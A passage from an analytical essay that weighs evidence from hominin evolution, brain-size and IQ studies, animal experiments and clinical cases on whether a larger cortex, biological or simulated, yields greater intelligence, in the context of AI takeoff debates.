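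He also argues that a brain 25% larger than average can't automatically produce superintelligence, because some people already have brains that large. Going by the table, that would be about 1,660 ml, well within today's range. This also counts against the steep curves above. With an exponent of 5.8, a person with a brain that size would be more than three times as able as the average person, and nobody has reported anything like that.

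### What better design does to the value of tissue

Yudkowsky infers more from the record by considering how selection shapes the way animals divide a limited supply of energy among their organs. If a little extra energy would produce more surviving offspring in the immune system than in the brain, selection would favour animals that moved energy from the brain to the immune system, until a little more energy would bring the same benefit in either.

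Suppose a mutation lets a human ancestor do the same thinking with 19% of the body's energy instead of 20%. If the animal already thinks well enough to outwit its prey, more thinking is worth little, and its descendants should evolve smaller brains and use less energy. The same should happen if extra neurons add hardly any thinking. Similarly, someone whose rooms are already bright enough spends less on lighting after buying efficient light bulbs.

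Yudkowsky concludes from the growth of hominin brains that better algorithms made additional brain tissue more valuable. Economists call it the Jevons paradox when more efficient use of a resource leads people to use more of it in total.

A simple model shows how much this rules out. Let s be the size of the brain, e the efficiency of its algorithms, and c the fitness lost per unit of tissue. Let the amount of thinking be e · s. Evolution favors the size with the greatest net benefit.

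- If the benefit is the logarithm of the amount of thinking, the best size is s = 1/c. Better algorithms leave it unchanged.
- If the benefit is the square root of the amount of thinking, the best size is s = e/(4c²). Algorithms that are four times as efficient lead to a brain four times as large.

If the drawbacks of a given brain size did not change, the growth of hominin brains is evidence against benefits that flatten as quickly as a logarithm. Benefits that rise with the square root of brain size would account for the growth, even though they also have diminishing returns.

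However, the burden of supporting each unit of brain tissue may not have stayed fixed. Tattersall and colleagues say that stone tools would have greatly improved the diet, and that larger brains required this improvement. If better food cut the burden to a quarter, the logarithmic version of the model would also produce a brain four times as large, with no improvement in algorithms. The strength of the equilibrium argument therefore depends on how strong the case is that more readily available energy did not drive the growth.

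The argument also combines two returns, how much a larger brain improves thinking and how much better thinking increases the number of offspring. Yudkowsky's example is the mathematician John von Neumann, whom many colleagues thought the cleverest person alive, and who had one child. Larger brains might have greatly improved thinking without adding many offspring, in which case natural selection would have favoured them only weakly.

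Applied to the recent past, the same reasoning suggests instead that returns diminish steeply. Tattersall and colleagues attribute the shrinking of the human brain to symbolic thought, a better algorithm that in their view produced superior results with less tissue. The equilibrium argument predicts that a better algorithm will lead to a smaller brain when returns diminish steeply. Yudkowsky allows in a footnote that this may have happened.

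The dates fit this explanation badly, though, and the cause of the decline in brain size remains unknown. Tattersall and colleagues place the start of symbolic thought at around 100,000 years ago, but the largest average brain size they report for humans comes from people who lived at least 50,000 years later. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* dates the decline to within the last 10,000 years. The paper's mathematical model of brain evolution produced a much smaller decline than the real one, about 20 grams, and produced it far too early.

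Yudkowsky adds that larger brains and better algorithms may each make the other more useful. An AI design that improved itself only weakly might therefore start improving rapidly if someone ran it on vastly more hardware. He sees almost no way to estimate how likely this is.

### A gain that may happen only once

Reaching the Moon took the work of many people. Humans far outnumber chimpanzees and communicate much better, so some of the difference in what the two species have achieved is due to population and language rather than to larger brains. Yudkowsky sets out this rival explanation in detail, although he doubts its conclusion. In this explanation, perhaps the ability to accumulate knowledge across generations is a threshold that our ancestors crossed once, and no further enlargement of the brain can repeat the gain.

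Jacob Cannell, who writes about brains and AI, roughly estimates that a human brain gets ten times as much training as a chimpanzee's, mainly because it is three times the size and its higher areas keep developing for about twice as long. He thinks language mattered more, because it lets people learn from words and skills that condense the experience of earlier generations, while a chimpanzee learns from its own life. The experience available to each person therefore grows with the population. This gave a large brain much more to learn, so language and brain size probably reinforced each other.

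Cannell expects a brain larger than ours to gain new skills and knowledge. He doesn't rule out another transformation as deep as language, but he sees no reason why extra size alone would produce one. But if extra size helped make language possible, even more might make something else possible. We can't tell from comparing humans with other apes, because that comparison includes only one such event.

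In his essay "Takeoff speeds" (2018), which *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes at length, the AI researcher Paul Christiano attributes the same gap to what evolution was selecting for. A chimpanzee's success depends little on inventing technology or building up knowledge, so simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at both could have gone unused for millions of years. Evolution does not select traits for their benefit to distant descendants, and it acts on individuals, who gain little from knowledge that makes their whole group powerful. Once evolution began to favor these abilities, they could improve very quickly from a low starting point.

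If Christiano is right, part of the gap between apes and people came from a backlog of easy improvements. AI developers have been trying to make their systems useful from the start, so fewer easy improvements should remain, and tripling the size of a machine should bring a smaller jump than the one from apes to people.

*Continuing the takeoffs debate* gives only a 50% chance that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and notes that animals have evolved other behaviours that benefit the group. Alternatively, culture may be of little use until animals can copy one another accurately. If each attempt to copy a skill succeeds with probability p, a chain of copying lasts 1/(1 − p) attempts on average, including the one that fails. That is 10 attempts at 90% accuracy, 20 at 95%, and 100 at 99%. A slightly better brain could therefore support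 far more culture without making any individual much more able.

Yudkowsky replies that humans may be only 1% of the way past the threshold. People can't transfer a complete skill from one mind to another, whereas AI systems could copy themselves and share their thoughts. He acknowledges the counterargument that going from no accumulation to 1% might multiply a civilisation's achievements more than going from 1% to 99%. But the printing press seems to have brought larger gains than speech or writing did, which is hard to explain if the largest gains came from that first step.

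This is a good reply to the claim that progress must stop near the human level, but it gives little support to the idea that a larger cortex would be more intelligent. Better sharing of knowledge would help a thousand copies of an ordinary cortex at least as much as it would help one enlarged cortex.

Another proposed threshold is more relevant to size. Humans can represent ideas that chimpanzees apparently can't, such as the number thirty-seven, and perhaps any mind this general can understand everything. Yudkowsky finds this much less plausible than the communication threshold, because many people try to learn linear algebra and fail. A patient person could simulate von Neumann's brain with pencil and paper and still not understand linear algebra, because their own brain would lack suitable concepts. Yudkowsky also doubts that chimpanzees could ever learn it, even if they could transfer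 skills directly between brains. So culture can't fully explain the difference between humans and chimpanzees, although this doesn't show whether apes lack brain tissue or the right brain design.

### Neanderthals and small-brained hominins

Brain size does not seem to explain why we have achieved more than Neanderthals did. Their brains were slightly larger than those of people today, and they lived across Eurasia for more than 300,000 years, but they built no cities and left no writing.

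Anthropologists have often answered that Neanderthal brains had different proportions. In *Neanderthal brain and cognition reconsidered*, Schoenemann, Holloway and colleagues (2026) tested whether these differences were large by modern standards. They used brain scans to estimate the volumes of 13 regions in American and Chinese people. In nine, the two modern groups differed more than Neanderthals reportedly did from early modern humans. The modern differences are not usually taken as evidence of an evolutionary gap in intelligence, so the researchers argue that the Neanderthal differences are weak evidence of one.

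The method of inferring the parts of a Neanderthal brain from the shape of the skull is far from ideal. Live Science's *Neanderthals' brains weren't to blame for their demise, new study suggests* quotes the researchers as saying that even larger differences may exist among modern populations, since they compared only two populations. In *Neanderthals may have been just as smart as modern human peers* (Cottier, 2026), Naomichi Ogihara, who worked on an earlier study that found a smaller cerebellum in Neanderthals, says that even a small average difference in cognition could matter over many generations.

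Neanderthals had brains about the same size as ours, which is a problem for the size argument whether or not they were as intelligent as we are. If they were, something other than individual intelligence, such as population or accumulated knowledge, explains why only our species built a civilisation. If they were less intelligent, brains of the same size can differ in ability because of their design.

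Some small-brained hominins may nonetheless have been capable of complex behaviour. *Homo floresiensis*, which lived on the Indonesian island of Flores and stood about a metre tall, had a brain barely larger than a chimpanzee's. Mahon writes that it made sophisticated tools and perhaps travelled by sea. *Homo naledi*, from South Africa, had a brain of around 500 ml. Fuentes, Kissel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Meaning-making behavior in a small-brained hominin, Homo naledi, from the late Pleistocene* that it carried its dead more than 30 metres below the surface, through over 80 metres of difficult passages, and buried some of them. They infer that this required planning, cooperation and probably firelight.

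The *Homo naledi* evidence is less secure than the tools from Flores. Many archaeologists disputed the team's 2023 claim that the species buried its dead, and much of the case for planning and fire rests on how hard the route through the cave seems today. But the Flores tools alone show that a hominin with an ape-sized brain could do things no living ape does. Both species also had small bodies, which may have left more of the brain free for tasks other than controlling the body. Neither is known to have matched the technology of its larger-brained relatives, so extra brain size may still have helped.

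### Tools, brains and time

Stone tools appeared before large brains. Tattersall and colleagues attribute the oldest tools to one or more *Australopithecus*-like species before about 2.8 million years ago, and find no growth in those species' brains afterwards.

Brains began to grow steadily around 2 million years ago. *Through Time and Across Traits* (Ben-Dor and Barkai, 2026) plots a published series of 233 skulls. The long-term trend in brain size is an increase of about 51% every million years, although periods of growth alternated with periods of little change. This exponential growth over time is not enough by itself to determine the returns to brain size.

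Estimating returns requires a measure of ability for the same period, but the archaeological measures give conflicting results. The number of steps in making a tool stayed almost flat until about 600,000 years ago, while brain volume rose by roughly 80% along the fitted line. The number of steps then climbed. The length of cutting edge that toolmakers got from each kilogram of stone rose sharply at first and levelled off in the Middle Palaeolithic. The greatest distance over which people moved stone grew about a hundredfold, to several hundred kilometres. By the toolmaking measure, extra brain tissue brought almost no gain for over a million years and then a large one, whereas by the cutting-edge measure the gains came early.

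Brain size and behaviour match best in *Homo heidelbergensis*. Its brain was larger than those of earlier species, and the first known throwing spears, tools with handles and built shelters date from its time. But a new species may have had a differently organised brain as well as a larger one. Tattersall and colleagues think most increases in size arrived with new species, while Ben-Dor and Barkai cite an analysis that found 64 to 88% of the growth within lineages. Gradual growth within a lineage would be somewhat better evidence about size, because the brain's organisation would have had less opportunity to change at the same time, though it could still have changed.

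The record is much clearer for the last 10,000 years, when farming, writing, science and spaceflight all appeared while average brain volume stayed the same or fell. Extra brain tissue therefore can't explain most of the progress from stone axes to Moon rockets. A fairer comparison would be between an Ice Age forager and a chimpanzee. The gap would still be wide, but the forager too would have learned most of what they knew from other people.

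### How much credit belongs to size

Large brains needed a lot of energy, yet they kept growing through most of the range from 450 to 1,500 ml. Tattersall and colleagues find that this growth happened independently in at least three lineages, in Africa, Europe and Asia. If extra tissue had been almost useless beyond ape size, selection should have stopped the growth early. More easily obtained food could explain how a lineage supported a larger brain, but not why the extra energy went to the brain instead of to muscle or offspring. The continued growth is reasonable evidence against steeply diminishing returns in that range, at least while brain design was also improving.

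We can't work out from human evolution how fast ability grows with brain size. Suppose again that people are a thousand times as able as chimpanzees, and that size, design and culture multiply one another's effects. If design and culture together account for a factor of 100, size accounts for 10, and ability grows as brain size to the power of 1.9. If they account for a factor of 500, size accounts for only 2 and the exponent is 0.6, which means diminishing returns. Fossils can't show which split is right, because no two hominin species are known to have had the same brain design at different sizes. The closest comparison is between people alive today, whose brains share one general design but vary in volume.

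## Brain size and ability within one species

On average, people with larger brains score slightly higher on intelligence tests, but healthy human brains cover a narrow range of sizes. Biologists have enlarged the brains of fish and mice. Disease sometimes produces human brains far outside the normal range, but it rarely changes only their size.

### How closely volume tracks test scores

Researchers usually express the link between brain size and intelligence as a correlation, r, which is 0 when two quantities have no linear relation and 1 when the data points all lie on a rising straight line. The square of r is the share of the variation in one quantity that is associated with variation in the other. In 1991, the first study to use MRI scans reported a correlation of 0.51 in 40 college students, which would make brain volume a fairly good guide to intelligence. Later, larger studies have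 found a much weaker link.

Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022), in *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, pooled 194 samples totaling 26,764 people. In healthy people, the correlation between brain volume and intelligence test scores was 0.24, so volume is associated with about 6% of the variation in scores. Someone whose brain is one standard deviation larger than average should score about 3.6 IQ points above average. Of two people picked at random, the one with the larger brain would have the higher score about 58% of the time.

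Gignac and Bates (2017), in *Brain volume and intelligence*, argue that the correlation between the two is about 0.40, mainly on the grounds that many studies use poor tests. They class a set of tests as excellent if it has at least nine tests, covers at least three kinds of ability and takes 40 minutes or more. Studies with excellent tests had a correlation of 0.39, compared with 0.21 for those with only fair tests. Short tests give noisy scores, which lower the measured correlation.

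They also corrected for samples whose members were too similar in intelligence. University students, for example, vary less than the general population, which weakens the measured correlation. If the true correlation is 0.30 and the spread of scores in a sample is 10% too narrow, the measured correlation will be about 0.26.

Pietschnig and colleagues agree that better tests give higher correlations. Without correcting for narrow samples, they found 0.31 for excellent tests and 0.19 for good ones. But only 565 people in Gignac and Bates's analysis took excellent tests, and newer studies have mostly found weaker links. When Pietschnig and colleagues analysed the enlarged collection of studies with much the same choices as Gignac and Bates, they got 0.34. They tried 432 reasonable ways of selecting and analysing the data and got correlations from 0.10 to 0.37.

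The two teams also disagree about selective publication. Gignac and Bates found no sign of it, while Pietschnig and colleagues found that published correlations were higher than unpublished ones (0.25 against 0.21) and that correlations have fallen over the years. One would expect this if small early studies were published mainly when their results were striking. Pietschnig and colleagues therefore treat their estimates as an upper limit.

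Two analyses of UK Biobank, a health study of British adults, largely avoid this problem, because each uses one large sample and follows a plan published in advance. Cox, Ritchie and colleagues (2019), in *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank*, had scans and at least one test score for 18,426 people. They combined four tests into a measure of general intelligence and found that it correlated with brain size at 0.28. Nave, Jung and colleagues (2019), in *Are Bigger Brains Smarter?*, found a correlation of 0.19 in 13,608 people, using a single test with 13 questions and a two-minute limit. When people took this test more than once, their scores correlated at only 0.60 to 0.69. Correcting for this unreliability raises the correlation with brain size from 0.19 to about 0.25.

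Nave and colleagues also controlled for height, sex, age and genetic ancestry, which reduced the correlation only slightly. Grey matter accounted for most of the correlation. An extra 100 cubic centimetres of brain was associated with about 0.4 more years of education. Both studies drew on the same pool of volunteers, so they do not independently confirm each other. The volunteers were better off than average and almost all of European descent.

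A typical study will therefore find a correlation of about 0.24 between brain size and measured ability. The correlation with ability itself is probably somewhat higher, because scores are noisy, and 0.3 is a reasonable estimate.

### Whether size is a cause

Brain size and ability could be correlated even if extra tissue did nothing to improve ability. Children in wealthy families may eat better, grow larger brains and go to better schools. Comparing siblings removes much of this problem, since they usually share parents and a home.

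Early comparisons of siblings found no link between brain size and ability. Schoenemann and colleagues (2000) studied 36 pairs of sisters and titled their paper "Brain size does not predict general cognitive ability within families". But a study of that size would detect a true correlation of 0.2 only about one time in five. Lee, McGue and colleagues (2019) note in "The causal influence of brain size on human intelligence" that the earlier studies that found no link all had fewer than 100 people. In their own data, the sibling with the larger brain tended to score higher, as did the sibling with the larger head circumference.

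Comparisons within families also rule out a correlation caused only by who marries whom, as Lee and Morris (2025) explain in a review of genetic research on intelligence. If intelligent people tended to marry people with large brains, their descendants would inherit genes for both, and the two traits would be correlated across the population even if neither affected the other. But a parent has two copies of each gene and passes on one at random. Within a family, a child who receives the version for a larger brain is therefore no more likely to receive a version for higher intelligence located elsewhere in the genome.

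Something that differs between siblings, such as a childhood illness, could still affect both brain size and intelligence, or intelligence could enlarge the brain. Geneticists have tested these possibilities by looking for an asymmetry in the effects of gene variants. If a larger brain raises intelligence, variants that enlarge the brain should also raise test scores, but other variants could raise scores without enlarging the brain, for instance by altering how synapses change during learning.

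Jansen, Nagel and colleagues (2020), in *Genome-wide meta-analysis of brain volume identifies genomic loci*, searched for genetic variants linked to brain volume in 47,316 people. At all 24 sites most strongly linked to brain volume, the variant for a larger brain was also associated with higher intelligence. If the directions were unrelated, this would happen by chance about once in 17 million times. Of the 243 sites most strongly linked to intelligence, only 151, or 62%, affected brain volume in the same direction. Lee and colleagues found a similar asymmetry for head size and years of education.

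Lee and Morris conclude that the link is "probably causal", but add that the pattern weakened when larger studies identified more sites. They suspect that volume is a proxy for something else, perhaps the number of neurons in certain regions. In that case the correlation with volume would understate the effect of the real cause. If neuron number correlated with volume at 0.7, and volume were related to ability only through neuron number, a correlation of 0.3 between volume and ability would imply a correlation of 0.43 between neuron number and ability.

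The newest studies look at the cortex in more detail. Chou, Fiecas and colleagues (2025), in *Cerebral cortical structures linked to intelligence*, analysed 11,289 UK Biobank participants who took the same two-minute test. The total area of the cortex accounted for 2.7% of the variation in scores, and its average thickness accounted for almost none. The cortical difference that matters between people, like the main difference between species, seems to be area rather than thickness. The location of the extra area also seems to matter. After Chou and colleagues adjusted for total area, people with relatively more cortex at the side of the frontal lobe scored higher, and people with relatively more at the back of the brain, where vision is processed, scored lower.

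Chou and colleagues then used Mendelian randomization, a method that treats the random inheritance of gene variants as a natural experiment. If cortical area affects intelligence, people who inherit variants for a larger cortex should score higher. They did, but variants for higher intelligence also predicted a larger cortex, and this reverse effect appeared stronger. Intelligent people may seek out experiences that change the cortex, or some variants may affect the two traits separately. In the second case, the method would produce false evidence that each trait affects the other.

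The same method suggests that brain growth in infancy matters. In *Early‑life head circumference is causally associated with adult executive function*, Feng, Jia and colleagues (2026) compared genetic data on head size at around 18 months with data on executive function in 427,037 adults. Executive function is the ability to keep a goal in mind and control one's attention. The genetic correlation was 0.20, and part of the effect seemed to come through a larger cortical area. The correlation for head size at birth was 0.13, which could be due to chance, but the two figures are too close to show that growth in infancy matters more than growth in the womb. General growth does not seem to explain the link, since *Mendelian randomization suggests that head circumference, but not birth weight and length* found no evidence that a baby's weight or length at birth affects intelligence.

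*Maternal dietary patterns, breastfeeding duration, and their association with child cognitive function* offers a more direct comparison, following 688 children from before birth. The 177 whose heads grew faster relative to other children's scored 4.9 IQ points higher at age ten, or 3.4 points after the researchers adjusted for other differences. Together, the sibling and genetic studies make it likely that brain size, or something closely tied to it, has a small effect on intelligence.

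### What the correlation predicts for a doubled brain

If the relation continued in a straight line, it would also predict the intelligence of a brain twice the normal size. The standard deviation of human brain size is often put at about 12% of the average. Each standard deviation then multiplies size by 1.12, so six of them roughly double it (1.12⁶ ≈ 1.97). With a correlation of 0.3, each standard deviation of brain size predicts a gain of 0.3 standard deviations in intelligence, so six predict a gain of 1.8, or 27 IQ points at 15 points per standard deviation.

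For a spread v and a correlation r, the general formula is

gain in IQ = 15 · r · ln 2 / ln(1 + v)

An average person's score would rise from 100 to 127, a level that about one person in 28 already reaches with an ordinary brain. If the correlation is 0.2, the score would rise to 118, which about one person in nine already reaches.

The result also depends on how much brain volume varies. In the UK Biobank data that Cox and colleagues used, the average brain was 1,168 cubic centimetres and the standard deviation was 111, or 9.5% of the average. With a smaller spread, a doubling equals more standard deviations. One can also treat a standard deviation as a fixed volume to add instead of a factor to multiply by.

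| Spread in brain size | Each standard deviation | Standard deviations in a doubling | IQ gain if r = 0.2 | IQ gain if r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | multiplies size | 6 | 18 | 27 |
| 9.5% | multiplies size | 7.6 | 23 | 34 |
| 12% | adds a fixed volume | 8.3 | 25 | 38 |
| 9.5% | adds a fixed volume | 10.5 | 32 | 47 |

Nave and colleagues' data give a similar estimate by a different method. An extra 100 cubic centimetres of brain tissue was associated with a test score 0.17 standard deviations higher, or about 2.6 IQ points. At that rate, another 1,168 cubic centimetres would add about 30 points.

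The top two rows assume a logarithmic curve, where each multiplication of brain size by the same factor adds the same number of points, and the bottom two assume a straight line, where points rise in proportion to the size added. Scores from ordinary people can't be used to tell which is right. With a 12% spread and a correlation of 0.3, a brain 20% larger than average is worth 7.2 points on the logarithmic curve and 7.5 on the straight line, and no study could detect that difference. A gentle exponential would fit the data just as well.

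The largest assumption is that the relation holds far outside the measured range. If brain sizes followed a bell curve, only about one person in a billion would be six standard deviations above average. Nave and colleagues report that the relation seemed weaker, or even absent, among people with the largest and smallest brains in their sample. This could mean that the gains from size level off, but few people were at the extremes, and some of them may have had undiagnosed medical conditions.

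The calculation also assumes that the whole correlation is causal, and that doubling a brain would add the same kind of tissue, in the same proportions, that distinguishes large-brained people from small-brained ones. The second assumption already fails when comparing men and women. Cox and colleagues cite men's brains as larger by an average of 1.41 standard deviations, so with their correlation of 0.28, men should score about six IQ points higher. But *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* reports that the average difference in intelligence is very small or zero, and suggests that other features of the brain's structure and connections compensate. A size difference well within the human range can therefore have little effect if it has a different origin, and the origin of an engineer's enlargement would differ from both of these.

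Some of the errors could make the prediction too low. If neuron number is the real cause and volume only a rough guide to it, doubling the neurons would add more than 27 points. A simulated cortex could also avoid the long signal delays of a large biological brain. But IQ is a ranking of people, so the calculation soon becomes meaningless. On the logarithmic curve, a cortex a thousand times human size, or about ten doublings, would have an IQ of 370, a score that isn't defined for any population.

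Even with these doubts, the human data fit a steep curve badly. The correlation predicts that a person whose brain is 25% larger than average will score about nine IQ points above average. The power law from the comparison with chimpanzees, which has an exponent of 5.8, predicts that the same person will be more than three times as able as average. IQ points don't convert into multiples of ability, but nobody would describe a person who scores 109 as three times as able as one who scores 100.

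### Animals with enlarged brains

Experiments on animals can test the effect of size more directly, because the researchers control which animals have larger brains. In 2013 Alexander Kotrschal, Niclas Kolm and colleagues reported in *Current Biology* that they had bred guppies, small freshwater fish, for brain size. They let pairs breed, then dissected the parents and weighed their brains. They started one set of lines from the offspring of parents with unusually large brains for their body size, and another from the offspring of parents with unusually small ones. After two generations, brain size differed by about 9% between the two sets.

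The researchers trained the guppies to tell two objects from four for food. Females from the large-brained lines did better than females from the small-brained lines, but males did not differ. In a later experiment, large-brained males were better at learning their way through a maze to a female. The same group also put large- and small-brained guppies into artificial streams with a predatory fish for five months. Large-brained females survived at a 13.5% higher rate than small-brained females, but brain size made no clear difference to males' survival.

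The large-brained guppies also had smaller guts, especially the males, and produced nearly a fifth fewer young in their first brood. This supports the idea that growing more brain tissue leaves a body with fewer resources for other things. It also gives some support to the argument that brain size is held back by biological limits that a simulated cortex would not have.

The biologists Susan Healy and Candy Rowe doubted that the number test had measured intelligence. Fish that are hungrier, bolder or better at seeing the objects could also learn faster, and selection may have changed these traits along with the brain. The later results weaken this objection but don't remove it. Kolm's group has since bred guppies for a larger telencephalon, the front part of the brain, relative to the rest. These fish did better at swimming round a transparent barrier to reach food, a task much like the cylinder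 test that MacLean and colleagues gave to 36 species.

In mammals, researchers have enlarged the cortex by changing how many neurons it produces before birth. The gene *ARHGAP11B*, which humans have and chimpanzees do not, makes certain cells in the developing cortex divide more often before they turn into neurons. In 2021 Lei Xing, Wieland Huttner and colleagues reported in *The EMBO Journal* that adult mice carrying the gene had a larger cortex than ordinary mice and more neurons in its upper layers, which mainly connect cortical areas with one another.

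Xing and colleagues tested whether the mice could learn where to find a reward and then relearn when the place changed. The mice with the human gene adapted better to the change, which the researchers call greater memory flexibility. They were also less anxious, so they may have explored more and found the new place sooner even if their memory was no better. The gene is also active in more than one kind of cell, so the experiment can't show that the extra neurons caused the improvement.

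The same gene enlarges the cortex of marmosets, which are small monkeys, and gives it folds that it normally lacks. Michael Heide, Huttner and colleagues reported this in 2020. They studied only fetuses, and so could not test ability, because they thought it unethical to let the animals be born when nobody could predict how the gene would affect their minds.

Extra neurons can also do harm. In 2014 Wei-Qun Fang, Nancy Ip and colleagues injected the drug XAV939 into the brains of mouse embryos. The drug increased the number of cells that produce upper-layer neurons, and the mice grew up with too many of these neurons. The excess neurons developed abnormal branches and synaptic spines, and inhibitory neurons were distributed differently across the layers. These changes altered the balance between excitation and inhibition. In behavioural tests, the mice showed less interest in other mice and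 more repetitive behaviour, which the researchers compared to autism.

Both groups of mice had extra neurons in the upper layers, but only one did better on a test. The drug caused a short, artificial burst of growth, whereas the gene was present throughout development, which may have given the rest of the brain more chance to adjust. The experiments also used different tests, and nobody has tried a range of doses to find where extra neurons stop helping. Human cortex has a larger share of inhibitory neurons than mouse cortex, so an engineer who added only excitatory neurons to a simulated human cortex might run into the same problem as Fang and colleagues.

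### Mice with a cortex grown from human cells

In September 2026 a team led by Sergiu Pașca at Stanford University described mice in which human tissue had replaced most of the cortex. Starr (2026) explains in *Scientists Grew Human Brain Tissue Inside Mice. Here's What Happened* that the researchers first engineered mice that never developed most of their cortex or hippocampus, a structure involved in memory. Shortly after birth, some of these mice received transplants of cortical organoids, small clumps of brain tissue grown from human cells in the lab.

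In an earlier experiment with newborn rats, the human tissue had competed for space with the animals' own, faster-growing cortex. The mice had no such competition, and within three months the human tissue made up more than 90% of their cortical tissue. It acquired blood vessels, became electrically active and sent connections as far as the spinal cord.

Pașca told Starr that "these are still mice", although *Scientists Created Mice With Half-Human Brains* (Hashemi, 2026) describes them in a way that might suggest human abilities. Their eyes, ears, whiskers and deeper brain structures are all those of a mouse. After about six months, the human tissue had reached only roughly the stage of a fetus's cortex halfway through pregnancy, and it had not formed organised layers. Human neurons take many years to mature, and a laboratory mouse rarely lives for more than two or three, so the tissue could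 never reach an adult state inside a mouse.

The researchers used a Y-shaped maze to compare working memory in normal mice, mice that lacked most of their cortex, and mice with the human tissue. This comparison can show whether the transplant makes up for the missing cortex, but not whether human tissue, or more tissue, would make a mouse more intelligent than normal, because no group had both a complete mouse cortex and human tissue. The maze is a simple test of whether an animal remembers where it has just been, so a better score would not be evidence of human-like reasoning.

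The experiment does show that cortical tissue can connect itself to another species' nervous system. This gives some support to Hawkins and Kurzweil's view that the cortex is adaptable and that its function depends heavily on its inputs and outputs. But these mice lacked the human body and the two decades of learning that a human cortex has.

### Very large and very small human brains

Megalencephaly is a brain size more than two standard deviations above the average for the person's age and sex. Many people with large heads come from large-headed families and have normal intelligence. But people whose brains are far above the normal range often have epilepsy, delayed development or an intellectual disability. In 1899 the Dutch physician G. C. van Walsem described the brain of a young man with epilepsy and a severe intellectual disability. It weighed 2,850 grams, about twice the average,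 and the correlation predicts an IQ of 127 for a brain that size.

A single case like this can't show that large brains are harmful, because the same disorder may have caused both the growth and the disability. Some people with megalencephaly have mutations in genes such as *PTEN*, which normally restrain cell growth. These mutations can alter the shape of neurons and their connections as well as brain size. Doctors are also more likely to scan someone who has seizures than someone who is doing well, so very large brains without problems are underrepresented in medical records.

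In most of these cases nobody has counted the neurons. An exception is a 2011 study by Eric Courchesne and colleagues, who examined the brains of seven autistic boys and six other boys after death. The autistic boys had 67% more neurons in the prefrontal cortex, and their brains were about 18% heavier than normal for their age. The sample is very small, and autistic people vary widely in ability. Still, the study shows that a large increase in the number of cortical neurons need not bring a general gain in intelligence.

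Primary microcephaly, at the other end of the range, is a group of inherited conditions in which the brain produces too few neurons before birth. In severe cases the brain is about a third of the normal size, close to the size of a chimpanzee's, but its overall layout is fairly normal. Most people with the condition have a mild to moderate intellectual disability, and many learn to speak.

These cases are the nearest thing to a human brain design at the size of an ape's. They suggest that design, together with growing up among people who talk, accounts for much of the difference between humans and chimpanzees, but that size also matters a good deal. With a 12% spread and a correlation of 0.3, the logarithmic version of the doubling calculation predicts an IQ of about 56 for a brain a third of normal size, while the straight-line version predicts 75. A mild to moderate disability fits 56 better,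 but the mutations may also damage the neurons that remain, in which case size would explain only part of the loss.

Among people without such conditions, brain size is a poor guide to individual ability. The brain of the Russian novelist Ivan Turgenev weighed about 2,012 grams, almost twice as much as that of the French novelist Anatole France, which weighed about 1,017. Both men were among the most admired writers of their time. France died at 80, and his brain had probably shrunk with age. Their careers are consistent with a correlation of 0.3 between brain size and ability, which leaves 91% of the variation in ability unexplained by brain size.

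### Losing a hemisphere

Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect one hemisphere of the brain to stop severe epilepsy, usually in a child. The operation roughly halves the working cortex. Running the doubling calculation in reverse gives a predicted loss of 19 to 27 IQ points, again assuming a spread of 12% and a correlation of 0.3.

In a 2004 study, Margaret Pulsifer and colleagues followed 71 children who had this operation at Johns Hopkins Hospital. Of the 53 with suitable test scores from before and after, 34 had scores that changed by less than 15 points. Some patients do remarkably well. In 1975 Aaron Smith and Oscar Sugar described a man whose left hemisphere, which normally handles most of language, had been removed when he was five. Twenty-one years after the operation, his language and intelligence were above average.

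The small changes after surgery do not show that half a cortex is as good as a whole one. The hemisphere that surgeons remove has usually been damaged for years, and its seizures may have been disrupting the healthy side. Before the operation, the other hemisphere has often already taken over much of the damaged one's work. Many of the children in Pulsifer's study had low scores before surgery and still had them afterwards, so "little change" often meant continuing disability. Those born with a malformed hemisphere did worst, probably because the remaining half was abnormal too.

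Smith and Sugar's patient is better evidence that normal intelligence doesn't strictly require the number of cortical neurons that most people have. He had above-average scores with a single hemisphere, which has about eight billion cortical neurons. But one exceptional case can't show how he would have scored with both hemispheres, and a child's brain reorganises itself far more readily than an adult's.

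### Hydrocephalus and the student with "virtually no brain"

The most dramatic claims about small brains concern hydrocephalus, in which fluid builds up in the ventricles, the hollow spaces inside the brain, and presses the tissue outwards against the skull. John Lorber, a paediatrician in Sheffield, scanned more than 600 people with hydrocephalus or related conditions. In 1980 the journalist Roger Lewin described Lorber's findings in a *Science* article titled "Is Your Brain Really Necessary?"

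One of Lorber's patients was a university student with an IQ of 126 and a first-class degree in mathematics. Lorber said the student had virtually no brain. He estimated that the tissue between the student's ventricles and the surface of the brain was about a millimetre thick, compared with the normal thickness of about 4.5 centimetres. He also reported that half of the patients whose ventricles filled 95% of the skull had IQs above 100.

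If this were right, it would seriously challenge any theory that ties ability to the amount of cortex. But 1970s scanners produced coarse images, which Lorber admitted were hard to interpret, and he never published detailed measurements that others could check. Critics replied that he had underestimated the remaining tissue, since slowly rising fluid can stretch and compress a brain without destroying most of its neurons. Animal experiments suggest that the fluid damages white matter first and leaves grey matter relatively well preserved.

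The volume of a layer of brain tissue depends heavily on its thickness. If the inside of the skull were a sphere with a radius of 7 centimetres, it would hold about 1,440 millilitres. A layer of tissue one millimetre thick around the inside would hold only about 60 millilitres, less than a twentieth of a normal brain, while a layer one centimetre thick would hold about 530. Total grey matter averaged 617 millilitres in Cox and colleagues' sample, so a one-centimetre layer would have room for most of a normal person's grey matter. On a blurred scan, a mistake of a few millimetres could make a compressed brain seem to be missing.

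In a better-documented case, published in *The Lancet* in 2007, Lionel Feuillet and colleagues described a 44-year-old French man who came to hospital with weakness in one leg. Scans showed greatly enlarged ventricles with only a thin layer of brain around them. He was married with two children and held a steady job as a civil servant. His IQ was 75, below that of about 95% of people, though popular accounts often present him as a man of normal intelligence who lacked 90% of his brain. The scans could not show how many neurons he had lost, because compressed tissue has more neurons in each millilitre.

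## What cortex-scale simulations have shown so far

Researchers have run simulated networks with as many neurons as a human brain, and in one case about six times as many. None of these networks has done anything intelligent, but none was trained, so they can't show what a trained network of the same size could do.

| Run | Neurons | Synapses | Model neuron | Times slower than a living brain | Did synapses change? | What the team measured |
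|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Izhikevich, 2005 | 100 billion | almost 1,000 trillion | Spiking, several types | 4.3 million | No | Brain rhythms |
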